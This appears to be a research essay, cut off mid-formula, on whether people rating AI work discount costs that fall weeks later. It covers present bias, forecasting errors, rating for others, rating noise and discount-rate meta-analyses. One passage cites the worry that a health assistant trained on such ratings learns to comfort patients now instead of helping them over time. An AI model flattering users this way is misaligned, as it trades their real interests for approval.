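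Optimism about free time can still produce the same result. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) used the experiment that ruled out present bias as the only cause of inconsistency to estimate how common this optimism is. In the morning, subjects divided tasks between that day and a day later in the week, and they could revise the division that evening. A week later, the researchers told some of them how much work they had put off and how badly they had predicted their bedtimes.

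Seeing a record of their past behavior should correct people's forecasts without making them more patient. Subjects who had put off work in the first week put off much less in the second if they saw their records. Those who saw their records also became more willing to bind themselves in advance, which suggests that some had learned about a real present bias. The researchers compared subjects with similar people who had seen no records, and attributed the inconsistency to mistaken beliefs in 39% of subjects, discounting in 25% and both in 21%. The remaining 15% fitted neither explanation. This matching is imprecise, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that mistaken forecasts play a large role even in the experiments that best support present bias.

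Not everyone postpones tedious work, either. In the *Task Completion without Commitment* experiment, 50 of 82 participants made consistent choices in every test. Of these, 29 always did the task on the first day if they could, even when waiting would have meant less effort. A user who likes to get unpleasant work out of the way might give more than full weight to a repair that stays on her mind for eight weeks.

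### Predicting how a repair will feel

A user may foresee the six hours correctly and still misjudge how unpleasant they will be. Psychologists call predictions about one's own feelings affective forecasts. The best-known finding about these forecasts is the impact bias, which means that people tend to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect their feelings.

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or refused tenure, a permanent academic post. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But in a survey of former assistant professors from the same university, those who had recently been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had received it.

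This is a problem for the idea that raters undervalue later costs. If a user vividly imagines the repair, the impact bias should make it seem worse than it will be. Suppose she dreads it as much as nine ordinary hours of work. She then values A at 10 − 9 = 1 hour and strongly prefers B, so w is 1.5. The impact bias is compatible with a w below 1 only if she never imagines the repair, or if she judges it from her current mood.

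Focalism, the tendency to think about one event and forget what else will be going on, helps to explain why a user might either exaggerate a later repair or overlook it. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, asked college football fans to predict how they would feel after their team won or lost. Fans who had first described how they would spend their time on a future day made less extreme predictions. A user who concentrates on the repair might therefore exaggerate how bad it will feel. At delivery, however, she is normally looking at a program that works, and she forgets the repair. No one has tested this with people rating code.

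Projection bias, which leads people to judge the future by their present mood, affects choices about food as well as work. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Hungry workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, even for a time of day when they would probably not be hungry. Augenblick and Rabin attributed their participants' reluctance to take on more tasks just after working to projection bias, but Breig and colleagues point out that these people may also have learned how unpleasant the tasks were, which would have improved their forecasts.

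A user who is relieved that her program runs may expect to feel untroubled by it in eight weeks. If she had spent the morning repairing old code, she might expect it to cause trouble. Gabaix and Laibson's model links projection bias to apparent impatience. In the model, the less clearly people can imagine the future, the more they rely on their present feelings to predict it. This can be sensible if feelings usually last, but people who overestimate how long their feelings last will rely on them too much.

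Duration neglect could also lower w when the repair is long and dull. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds during which the water became slightly warmer. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. They seem to have judged each trial by its worst moment and its ending, and paid little attention to its length.

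That experiment concerned memory, but people base forecasts partly on what they remember. An engineer who spent six tedious hours on a repair that ended with a satisfying fix may remember it as a minor nuisance. She would then underestimate the next repair, even if she thought about it when the work was delivered. Remembering a short, frightening failure might instead lead her to overestimate the burden of a one-hour problem.

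Psychologists disagree about how strong the impact bias is. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that much of it comes from how researchers word their questions. Researchers often ask people how they will feel if, say, their candidate loses an election, and later ask how they feel in general, without mentioning the election. People take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think about the loss. When Levine and colleagues asked about feelings towards the event both times, people accurately predicted how intense those feelings would be.

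Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* that this review overlooked contrary evidence and used unsound methods. The dispute is mainly about how much people exaggerate the intensity of their feelings. If Levine and colleagues are right, a user who thinks about the repair will give it roughly its proper weight, and w will be close to 1 instead of above it. Neither position gives a reason to expect raters to underweight a cost they clearly have in mind.

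### Spelling out the cost

Suppose a patient user thinks there is a 50% chance that delivery A will need six hours of repair. She expects to lose three hours, so she values A at 7 and prefers it to B. If someone convinces her that the repair is certain, she values A at 4 and prefers B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, her chance of choosing A falls from 73% to 12%.

A user who is also present-biased should change her mind less completely. With a β of 0.83, the average in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, and the same 50% estimate, she starts with a w of about 0.42 and an 82% chance of choosing A. Once she knows the repair is certain, w rises to 0.83 and the chance falls to 27%. The more of the discount comes from poor foresight, the more it should shrink when raters learn about the later cost.

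Information has changed similar decisions outside AI. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which Liebman and Luttmer explained to older workers how delaying retirement would raise their US Social Security payments. A year later, the share who were working was four percentage points higher. But many financial education programmes have had little effect, and researchers disagree about how well they work. In an earlier working paper, Enke and Graeber found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. A warning about maintenance might therefore influence an unsure annotator more than a confident one, even if both had missed the same problem.

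Hindsight ratings of chatbots, which people give after seeing a real or simulated outcome, come close to a direct test. Describing the outcome in advance instead may cause focalism. A detailed account of A's repair, with nothing about B, could push w above 1 and make the original discount look larger than it was. To avoid this, raters should get an equally detailed account of what happens after each delivery, including the weeks in which B needs no work.

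## The case that present bias hardly applies to people who rate for others

A hired annotator who compares deliveries A and B doesn't gain A's 10 hours or do its 6 hours of repair, and she earns the same whichever she picks. If present bias is a pull towards one's own immediate pleasures, it is hard to see why it would make her prefer A.

Nobody seems to have made this argument in full about AI raters. A sceptic has to assemble it from research done for other purposes: an account of what present bias is, experiments in which people made choices over time for someone else, findings on how people treat future losses, and a study of inconsistent ratings. Only the ratings study used data from AI training research. The experiments used general laboratory subjects, many of them students.

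### Present bias is about immediate experience

In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) list lessons from twenty years of economic research on the subject. One, which Ericson and Laibson also stress, is that people discount according to when they feel pleasure or discomfort, which may not be when money changes hands. Someone who pays for a coat today, for example, mostly gives up things she would have bought later. Another is that present bias "is about now", as the quasi-hyperbolic function assumes, though O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that few studies have directly compared that function with the hyperbolic one.

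Everything that distinguishes A from B happens after the annotator has moved on to the next comparison. Suppose she cares about the user's hours as much as her own and has a β of 0.83. She discounts A's savings, A's repair and B's savings by the same factor, so A is worth 0.83 × 4 = 3.3 hours to her and B 0.83 × 6 = 5. She still prefers B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula she picks A 16% of the time, compared with 12% for someone with no present bias and 27% for a user who has the same β and gets A's savings immediately.

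O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn that economists sometimes blame present bias for behaviour that has other causes. They suspect that people behave differently in different settings mainly because their tastes and constraints differ, and less because their β does.

### Scheduling somebody else's work

An annotator might still discount on the user's behalf by treating the user's present as more important than the user's future. The closest test is Kölle and Wenner's *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?* (2021), in which 240 people in Cologne turned letters into three-digit code numbers. As in the week-by-week design of Augenblick and colleagues, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, first in week 1 and again in week 2, but they did so for another participant as well as for themselves.

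When people chose for themselves, they gave 4.7% fewer tasks to week 2 if they decided that week than if they decided earlier. When they chose for someone else, the drop was 1.3%, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two estimates of β was statistically significant. Participants were about as consistent when choosing for others as for themselves, so carelessness does not seem to explain the smaller drop.

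| Choosing for | Tasks given to week 2, chosen in week 1 | Tasks given to week 2, chosen in week 2 | β | δ per week | β × δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 23.85 | 22.73 | 0.916 | 1.026 | 0.94 |
| Someone else | 23.35 | 23.05 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.94 |

This is good evidence that present bias weakens when people choose for others, but it doesn't show that they give later work more weight. On the day itself, the weight on work a week away is β × δ, which was the same in both cases (last column). Participants were less present-biased for others but slightly more willing to put work off for them in general. The exact match is partly luck, because the estimates of δ are imprecise and the experiment was not designed to measure it. Even so, a rater with no present bias may give a later burden no more weight than a present-biased rater does.

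*(Im)patience by proxy* (De Oliveira and Jacobson, 2021), an American experiment, points more clearly in that direction. The researchers recruited 220 students in pairs of friends and had them schedule dull typing, either immediately or six weeks later. Each student made ten decisions for herself and ten for her friend or a stranger. When they knew nothing about the other person's patience, students assigned that person 2.1 fewer minutes of immediate work than themselves, leaving more for later. The gap was 2.8 minutes for strangers and 1.4 for friends, though the latter was only marginally significant.

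The students did not generally put work off. When each minute of work now replaced exactly one minute later, they took about 39 of the 60 minutes immediately. De Oliveira and Jacobson did not try to separate present bias from other discounting, so their result does not contradict Kölle and Wenner's finding that people show less present bias when they choose for others.

They think the students meant well but believed that other people were less patient than themselves. In another version of the experiment, each student first learned how patient the other person claimed to be. The gap then disappeared for friends, although the change was too small to rule out chance. For strangers, the gap hardly changed. An annotator could similarly expect users to want quick results and choose A as a favour to them, even though she would want B for herself.

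Experiments with money also conflict. Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2013), in *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It*, describe earlier brain scans in which areas linked to emotion and reward responded more strongly to immediate rewards than to delayed ones. This did not happen when people chose for a stranger. That suggests people feel less temptation when choosing for others, but according to Kölle and Wenner, the one earlier experiment that directly compared present bias for oneself and for another person found no overall difference. De Oliveira and Jacobson cite studies in which people were more patient with other people's money or a charity's, and others in which they chose for a spouse or a stranger just as they chose for themselves. In *Time preferences in decisions for others* (2021), subjects became more impatient when their decisions affected other people's payoffs, and those who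 behaved more altruistically tended to be more impatient for others.

### Why a later loss may keep most of its weight

People usually discount future losses less than future gains, which psychologists call the sign effect. *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?* reports Richard Thaler's early estimates, which put discount rates for gains at three to ten times those for losses. *Introducing Upfront Money Can Decrease Discounting in Intertemporal Choices with Losses* includes a pair of choices in which 87.5% of people preferred gaining 210 yuan in a week to gaining 250 yuan in five weeks, but only 53.8% chose to lose the larger sum later when the same sums were losses. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* also found the effect in cigarette smokers.

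One exception is *Gain-loss asymmetry in neural correlates of temporal discounting*, a small brain-imaging experiment whose participants discounted losses much more steeply than gains, with an average k of 2.13 per month for losses and 0.28 for gains. Most of the evidence also concerns money, and Wang (2025) found in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* that present bias is weaker for money than for other rewards.

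If the usual pattern holds for code, raters should count most of A's repair. Suppose a delay of eight weeks takes 20% off the value of a gain (a hyperbolic k of about 0.03 per week). With Thaler's ratios, the same delay would take only 2–8% off a loss. The rater would then value A at 4.1 to 4.5 hours and prefer B, valued at 6 hours.

On this view, the main distortion in ratings at delivery would be too little credit for work that brings benefits later, rather than too little penalty for work that causes trouble later. For example, a delivery C might save 2 hours now and 5 more in week eight because it comes with good tests. It saves 7 hours altogether, one more than B. A rater who takes 20% off later gains values C at 6 hours and has no reason to prefer it to B.

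However, whether the repair counts as a loss depends on how the rater looks at it. She can think of A as adding six hours of work in week eight, or of B as saving six hours. If she sees the hours as saved, they are a later gain, and she may discount them more steeply than a loss.

Dread helps to explain why some people would rather get a loss over with. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* gives two reasons why waiting for something bad hurts more than waiting for something good pleases. Losing $100 may feel as bad as gaining $200 feels good, so a loss gives people more to dread than a gain of the same size gives them to look forward to. Waiting for a holiday also mixes pleasure with impatience, while waiting for an electric shock is only unpleasant. People feel dread during the wait, so present bias need not reduce it. A user who knows about the repair may start worrying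 about it on the day she receives A.

Annotators don't have to dread repairing the work they rate, which weakens the sceptic's case where it should be strongest. In *Asymmetry between gains and losses* (2021), 43 students chose between losing 10 yuan immediately and losing a larger sum, up to 30 yuan, one to four weeks later. They took the immediate loss more often for themselves than for another person, but their choices about gains showed no significant difference. Like De Oliveira and Jacobson's students, they were more willing to leave a later cost to someone else than to themselves. The sign effect may therefore lead users to give later costs more weight in their ratings than annotators do.

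### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

Raters can pass a discount on to an AI system only if it affects their ratings consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings do not express a preference. It draws on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference only when asked, and base it on whatever they happen to notice.

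Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two existing data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was. The researchers found pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two similar requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

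The researchers also classified 44 cases in which someone had scored exactly the same exchange inconsistently. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% to be preferences made up on the spot, and only one case to be a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these ratings for being inconsistent, the shares do not show how common non-attitudes are in general.

The sceptic can use this result to argue that apparent discounting may only be noise. Suppose 30% of raters choose between A and B by tossing a coin, and the rest count the whole repair. A wins 23% of the time, just as it would if everyone had a w of 0.86. If A needed only one hour of repair, the coin tosses would make raters seem to count that hour as two and a half. Noise pulls choices towards an even split, so it can make raters seem to discount repair time in one comparison and exaggerate it in another. It may also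 explain some of the conflicts between experiments on choosing for others, if people in some of them took less care over a stranger's outcomes.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which remained among raters who passed attention checks. None of their tests involved a delayed outcome, so they did not measure whether a rater's discounting is stable.

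A preference formed on the spot can still be biased in a consistent direction. If raters base it on what they notice at delivery, focalism could lead many of them to leave out the repair, even though none has a settled attitude to the future. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves warn that a health assistant might learn to say what comforts patients in the moment rather than what helps them over time.

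The PluriHarms data suggest that inconsistent ratings do not always cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The lower scores may not reflect real leniency, because random scoring would also lower the average if most of the prompts were clearly harmful.

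### What raters do feel at once

The sceptical argument applies much less to ordinary users. Even if most of the 10 hours come later, a user immediately enjoys seeing her program work, so her thumbs up can reflect present bias in a way that an annotator's choice between the same two programs would not.

Every rater also feels the effort of checking. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a similar case, in which naive people put off the effort of improving their retirement savings and so receive money later than they could have.

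For an annotator on a fixed fee, though, checking depends less on patience than on how much she cares about the user. If an hour of checking would save the user 1.2 hours on average, as in the earlier example, she will do it only if she values an hour of the user's time at least 0.83 times as much as an hour of her own.

When Kölle and Wenner asked participants to divide tasks between themselves and another person, whose effort it was affected their choices much more than present bias did. When both people would work that day and each task counted equally, 32% of participants gave themselves no tasks, and the rest took about 36% of the tasks on average. Participants took on 6.7% fewer tasks when they decided on the day of the work instead of a week ahead, but the corresponding drop was 4.1% even when all the work was still a week away, and the difference between these drops was not significant.

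### A cost that somebody else pays

An annotator with no present bias may foresee the repair perfectly and still leave it out of her rating because somebody else will do it. Making her more patient would not fix this incentive problem, because the delay is not why she leaves the repair out.

Indifference alone would not make her choose A. If she didn't care what happened to the user, she would ignore both the 10 hours saved and the 6 hours lost, and would have no reason to prefer either program. De Oliveira and Jacobson considered whether their students were indifferent to others and rejected the idea, because the students' choices for others responded sensibly to how much extra work a delay would cause. To favour A, an annotator needs a reason to care about the immediate result and not the later one, and her employer can easily give her one. A supervisor can run both programs on the day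 she rates them and see that A does more, but under the six-week contract that Lambert describes, the annotator has finished the job before the repair is due.

Suppose she therefore counts all of A's savings but only a tenth of its repair. She values A at 9.4 hours and picks it 97% of the time. An analyst who assumed she was discounting the future would estimate a β of 0.1, well below even the 0.281 in Reddinger's experiment. With a hyperbolic curve, the analyst would get a k of 1.125 per week, which implies that she gives a cost one year away less than 2% of its weight, even though she might save carefully for her own retirement.

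Changing the date of the repair would help tell these explanations apart. If the user had to do the repair on the day of delivery, an annotator who was discounting the future would count nearly all 6 hours, while one who gave little weight to other people's work would still count about 36 minutes. The analyst could also keep the repair in week eight and ask the annotator to imagine doing it herself. If she then switched to B, she had given the repair little weight in her first rating mainly because the user would be doing it.

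## How much weight a cost loses over weeks and months

A user prefers delivery A (10 hours saved now, 6 lost to repairs in week eight) to delivery B (6 hours saved now) only if she discounts the repair time by more than a third. Estimates of β from single experiments with tedious work range from 0.28 to 0.92, which is too wide to predict her choice. Economists have since pooled many such experiments, and psychologists have measured how steeply ordinary adults discount delayed money.

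Nobody appears to have measured a discount rate in people who rate AI work. The pooled figures come from general experimental subjects, about half of them students. The closest evidence on professionals comes from software developers who answered a questionnaire about maintenance.

### Pooled estimates of present bias

Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang combined 86 studies of the quasi-hyperbolic model. They estimated an average β of 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). People were more present-biased about real effort than about money, but less than about things they consume. Since a repair takes effort, its β probably lies between the two averages.

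With a β of 0.938, the user values A at 4.4 hours, and with a β of 0.750, at 5.5 hours. She values B at 6 hours in both cases, so she prefers B. For non-monetary rewards, though, the margin is only half an hour, and at the bottom of the confidence interval, a β of 0.643, she values A at 6.1 hours and picks it.

The estimates have also changed as data accumulated. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), an earlier version of the same project, covered 62 papers and reported a β of 0.66 for non-monetary rewards, based on only 13 estimates, six of them for effort. With a β of 0.66, A beats B by about two minutes.

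In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the convex time budget, a method in which subjects divide money or tasks between two dates. The Berkeley experiment by Augenblick and colleagues used the same method. The average β was 0.98 to 0.99 for money and 0.88 to 0.91 for effort, depending on the statistical model.

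### Selective reporting

Averages like these can mislead if researchers report some results and not others. Suppose the true β is 1, meaning nobody is present-biased, and twenty small studies measure it with a lot of error. Some will get 0.8 and some 1.2. A team that gets 1.2 may suspect a mistake and not publish the result, or try other analyses until the number looks normal. A journal may also reject the paper. The average of the published results will then fall below 1.

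Meta-analysts check for missing results by plotting each estimate against its standard error. If none are missing, the points should form a funnel, with precise studies close to the true value and imprecise ones scattered equally on both sides of it. If one side of the funnel is thin, results are probably missing.

In their 2021 data on money, Cheung and colleagues found that too few of the imprecise estimates of β were high. When they regressed β on the standard error, the slope was −1.57, so a study with a standard error of 0.1 reported a β about 0.16 lower, on average, than a perfectly precise study would have. To correct for this, they removed the studies that made the funnel plot lopsided, recalculated its centre, and filled in the results that seemed to be missing. This raised the average β for money from 0.82 to 0.87.

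The two teams disagree about effort, which matters more for repairs. Cheung and colleagues found no sign of selective reporting for non-monetary rewards, in 2021 or later. Imai and colleagues found more selective reporting in effort experiments than in money experiments. Two of their corrections gave a β for effort of 0.90 and 0.93, and they settled on that range. Another correction raised it to 0.99, which would leave almost no present bias.

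Both results are tentative because Imai and colleagues had only 24 estimates for effort, from nine studies. With so few points, a funnel plot can look lopsided by chance or fail to show a real gap. If their range is right, the user values A at about 4.5 hours and prefers B by a comfortable margin.

### From discount rates to weights

Psychologists more often estimate the hyperbolic rate k. Unlike β, k discounts a repair more the further off it is. Many psychologists estimate it with a questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later.

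In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999), Kirby, Petry and Bickel offered 56 heroin users and 60 people of similar age choices between $11–80 immediately and $25–85 after one week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they had chosen. The comparison group's discount rate (k) was about 0.013 per day, and the heroin users' was twice as high. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues use 0.013 as their human benchmark and report lower rates for language models.

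The answer to each question shows whether a person's k is above or below a certain value. *Evaluation of delay discounting as a transdiagnostic research domain criteria indicator* (Levitt, Oshri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of $30 today or $80 in 30 days. Someone who finds these equally good has a k of about 0.056, because 80/(1 + 0.056 × 30) is about 30. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) includes a choice between $80 today and $85 in 157 days. Someone who finds those equally good has a k of only 0.0004. A person with a k of 0.013 would wait 30 days for the $80 but would not wait 157 days for an extra $5.

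At a discount rate of 0.013 per day, a cost 56 days away keeps a weight of 1/(1 + 0.013 × 56), or 0.58. The user then values A at 6.5 hours and prefers it to B. The table compares this result with those from the pooled estimates of β, with δ set at 1 and the savings treated as immediate. The last column again uses the Bradley–Terry formula and counts one hour as one point.

| Measure | Weight at one week | At eight weeks | At six months | Chance of choosing A (repair in week eight) |
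|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.938 (money) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 16% |
| β = 0.90–0.93 (effort) | 0.90–0.93 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.90–0.93 | 17–20% |
| β = 0.750 (non-monetary rewards) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 38% |
| k = 0.013 per day (money) | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 63% |

A β of 0.750 discounts a repair due next week more than Kirby's rate does. The two curves cross at about 26 days. At Kirby's rate, the user switches from B to A once the repair is more than 38 days away.

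Adding a δ below 1 would lower the first three rows, but the discounting would have to be fairly steep to change the choice. With a β of 0.750, δ would have to reduce the value by a further 11% over eight weeks for A to be chosen. At that rate, an outcome a year away would lose more than half its value to δ alone.

The result for k depends less on whether the savings count as immediate. If they arrive an average of three days after the rating, present bias no longer favours A, but the user still prefers A at Kirby's rate, by about 6.2 hours to 5.8.

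Kirby's figure does not apply to everyone. *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine* reports an average k of 0.045 among healthy people who answered the same kind of questionnaire. At that rate, the repair would have a weight of only 0.28, and A would have a 91% chance.

But a few very impatient people can raise an average k a lot, and the rates in that experiment were strongly skewed. Suppose one user has a k of 0.005 and another has a k of 0.085, which also average 0.045. Their weights on the repair are 0.78 and 0.17, which average 0.48. The average weight in a mixed group is always higher than the weight at the group's average k, because the curve flattens as k rises.

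### Why accepted measures disagree

A repair eight weeks away keeps 75–94% of its weight under the pooled estimates of β and 58% under Kirby's rate, k. Much of the gap arises because k includes more than present bias. The sooner reward in Kirby's questionnaire always comes today, so k also includes the ordinary discount for waiting and any doubt about being paid.

*Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2019) summarises an experiment by Coller and Williams in which students chose between $500 in one month and a larger sum in three months, so neither option was immediate. The students' average annual discount rate was 17.5–20%, which means the extra two months reduced the money's value by only about 3%. At Kirby's rate, money loses 42% of its value over nearly the same period when the alternative is money today. If β is 0.938, present bias about money accounts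 for only about 6 percentage points of that difference, so other factors must explain most of it.

One possible explanation is the size of the rewards. Levitt and colleagues note that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Kirby's sums were all under $100, and six hours of a software engineer's time usually costs more. If k for the repair were about a third lower than Kirby's figure, the user would prefer B again.

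The hyperbolic formula also assumes that $80 is 2.67 times as good as $30. Someone may find it only twice as good, because the first few dollars matter most. If that person is indifferent between $30 today and $80 in 30 days, their k is 0.033 instead of 0.056. Some economists correct for this by also asking people to choose between gambles, but people may value money differently when there is risk. Cheung and colleagues found that such corrections made no clear difference to β in their 2021 data, and suggested that the corrections mainly change δ.

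Measured discount rates also depend on how the question is asked. In a choice task, people pick one of two options, and in a matching task, they name the amount that would make the two equally good. Becker and colleagues report that matching tasks produce lower discount rates than choice tasks, and that people discount more steeply when the options offered imply very high rates. In the 2021 meta-analysis, β did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical payments.

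Cheung and colleagues also found stronger present bias in the general adult population than among university students, and weaker present bias in online experiments than in laboratories. Many hired annotators are adults outside universities, which suggests stronger present bias, but they also work online, which suggests weaker. Imai and colleagues found stronger present bias about money when subjects got the "immediate" payment before the session ended than when they might get it later that day.

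A person's answers to money questions are consistent without being a good guide to the rest of her behaviour. Levitt and colleagues gave Kirby's questionnaire to nearly 1,400 adults in Canada, with hypothetical sums, and had to drop only about 3% for careless or inconsistent answers. That is far better than the consistency Ghafouri and colleagues found in ratings of chatbots. Yet in *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, the correlation between k and another measure of willingness to wait was only −0.34. (It is negative because people with a high k wait less.)

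Present bias about money may not carry over to effort. Cheung and colleagues cite two experiments that measured the same people's β for different rewards. The correlation was 0.60 between money and food, but −0.05 between money and effort. So even if Kirby's rate accurately describes how a user discounts money, it may be a poor guide to how she weighs six hours of work.

### Developers choosing between a feature and a library

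Becker and colleagues studied technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and make later changes harder. They asked 33 developers at two large software companies in Greece a question about maintenance. The developers had about seven years' experience on average.

Each developer imagined managing a project that was ahead of schedule, with a week to spare. They could spend five days on a feature planned for the next round of work, or spend them adding a software library that brought no new functions but had "a 60% chance of saving you __ person days of effort" over the project. They filled in the blank with the smallest number that would make them prefer the library. They answered first for a one-year project, then for projects lasting one, two, three, four, five and ten years.

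A developer who only wanted to recover the five days would need 8.3 days, since 60% of 8.3 is 5. Answers ranged from 1 day to 80. The researchers calculated the discount rate as ln(F/P)/t, where P is the answer for a one-year project, F is the answer for a longer project, and t is the number of extra years. Someone who asked for 10 days in a one-year project and 20 in a two-year project had a discount rate of 69% a year.

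Most developers asked for more in longer projects, but their annual rates fell with project length. A follow-up, *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues, 2019), reports a median discount of about 70% for a move from one year to two and roughly 40% for a move from four years to five. The curves for the two companies were almost identical, although individuals differed widely. The two most experienced people in the sample and the youngest did not discount at all.

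If 70% were a constant annual rate, a repair in eight weeks would keep about 90% of its weight and the user would prefer B. The falling rates suggest that developers might discount more steeply over weeks, but the questionnaire included no delay that short.

Fagerholm and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with 129 people in Switzerland, Romania, Greece, Germany, the UK and Brazil. Most were professionals and 13 were students. The median rate was again positive and falling, and this time answers ranged from 1 to 700 days.

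The researchers also asked about each person's background. People who had been responsible for more kinds of work, out of seven that included testing, software architecture and maintenance, discounted less. Age, years of work, training and the team's working style made no detectable difference.

Fagerholm and colleagues suggest that varied work makes distant outcomes easier to picture. This agrees with Gabaix and Laibson's prediction that people discount less in areas they know well, and it would be a reason to choose expert reviewers who have done maintenance themselves. The statistical evidence is moderate (p = 0.02), but five background factors were tested. If none of them mattered, there would still be roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one would reach that level.

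### What the developers' answers measure

The falling rates may have more to do with how developers read the question than with impatience. A longer project delays some of the savings, but it also gives the library more years to save time. Some developers seem to have wanted a certain amount of time saved per year. One wrote that the library had to repay its own cost and that of the postponed feature "at least over every year".

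Someone who wants 10 days for each year of the project would answer 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100. For these answers, the formula gives discount rates of 69% for the two-year project, 40% for the five-year project and 26% for the ten-year project. The first two almost exactly match the figures that Fagerholm and colleagues give for the original study. A shared rule of thumb would explain why the two companies' curves matched so well. This is a simpler explanation than a shared national and company background, which Becker and colleagues wondered about.

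The follow-up gives stronger evidence of such a rule. For each person, the researchers plotted the share of value that savings kept as the project grew from one year to ten, and measured the area under the line. Someone who gives the same answer for every project scores 9, and someone who asks for a fixed amount per year scores 2.43. The median score was 2.43 among German respondents, 2.46 among people with narrow experience, and 9 among both British respondents and people with broad experience. Many people therefore seem to have either scaled their answer to the project's length or kept it the same.

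People could scale their answer without caring less about the future, because a library needs some upkeep every year and the feature the developer gave up might also have stayed useful. People with broad experience may therefore appear more patient only because they more often read the blank as a total.

Steep hyperbolic discounting would produce similar rates. A developer with Kirby's k of 0.013 per day, who pictured all the savings arriving at the end of the project, would have a discount rate of 60% for a two-year project and 36% for a five-year one. She would give a repair in eight weeks a weight of 0.58, while a developer who just wanted a fixed amount per year might give it full weight. It is hard to tell the two apart from their discount rates alone.

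The number of days developers asked for is more informative. At Kirby's rate, a saving one year away keeps 17% of its value, so the developer would want the library to save about 48 days before choosing it in a one-year project. In a ten-year project she would want it to save about 400 days, five times the highest answer in the original study. One developer in that study explained an answer of 10 days by starting with the five days of work, adding one day as a gain and adjusting for the 40% chance of failure, with no discount for delay. Developers like this one would probably give the work of a repair in week eight most of its full weight.

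The 60% chance multiplies both answers in the formula, so it cancels out unless people trust it less in longer projects. The list of project lengths is a bigger worry, because six nearly identical questions in a row may have led people to think their answers should change.

The questionnaire was also about time that a developer might save, whereas A's repair is time she would lose. If the sign effect holds for working hours, developers should discount the repair less than their answers imply. But Becker and colleagues cite work by Soman and colleagues in which consumers seemed to discount the effort of redeeming a coupon more than the reward, so a coupon looked more attractive when they would redeem it later. On that evidence, a user might discount six hours of repair more steeply than a later benefit.

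The developers imagined managing a project themselves, which makes them more like users than annotators. Becker and colleagues report that Amanatidis and co-authors found developers more willing to recommend fixing technical debt in someone else's project than in their own, and point out that developers don't have to do the work they recommend for others. An expert reviewer might therefore demand more maintainable code from an AI system than she would bother to write herself.

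No later study appears to have asked developers about delays of weeks, or about a fixed amount of repair work when only its date changes.

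## Ratings at delivery compared with later outcomes

Researchers can look for a discount directly by comparing people's ratings of a piece of work at delivery with what happened afterwards. If a user approves of delivery A (10 hours saved now, 6 lost to repairs in week eight) and regrets it in week eight, she probably left something out of her rating.

A user who regrets choosing A may have been present-biased, or she may have been patient but doubted that the repair would be needed. In either case, she values the repair at 4 hours in week eight and wishes she had chosen B, so her regret does not show why she chose A. An annotator who did not count the repair because someone else would do it has no reason to regret the choice.

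Some regret also comes from bad luck. Suppose patient users give the repair a 60% chance, and so value A at 6.4 hours. If they are right about the odds, 60% will later lower that value to 4 hours and 40% will raise it to 10, so the average stays at 6.4. A fall in the average rating is therefore better evidence of a problem than individual disappointments.

### Showing raters the outcome

The most direct evidence from people rating AI comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), raters see a simulated outcome before they judge.

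Their theory starts from the idea that advice is worth whatever follows when the user acts on it. They write this as

U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t),

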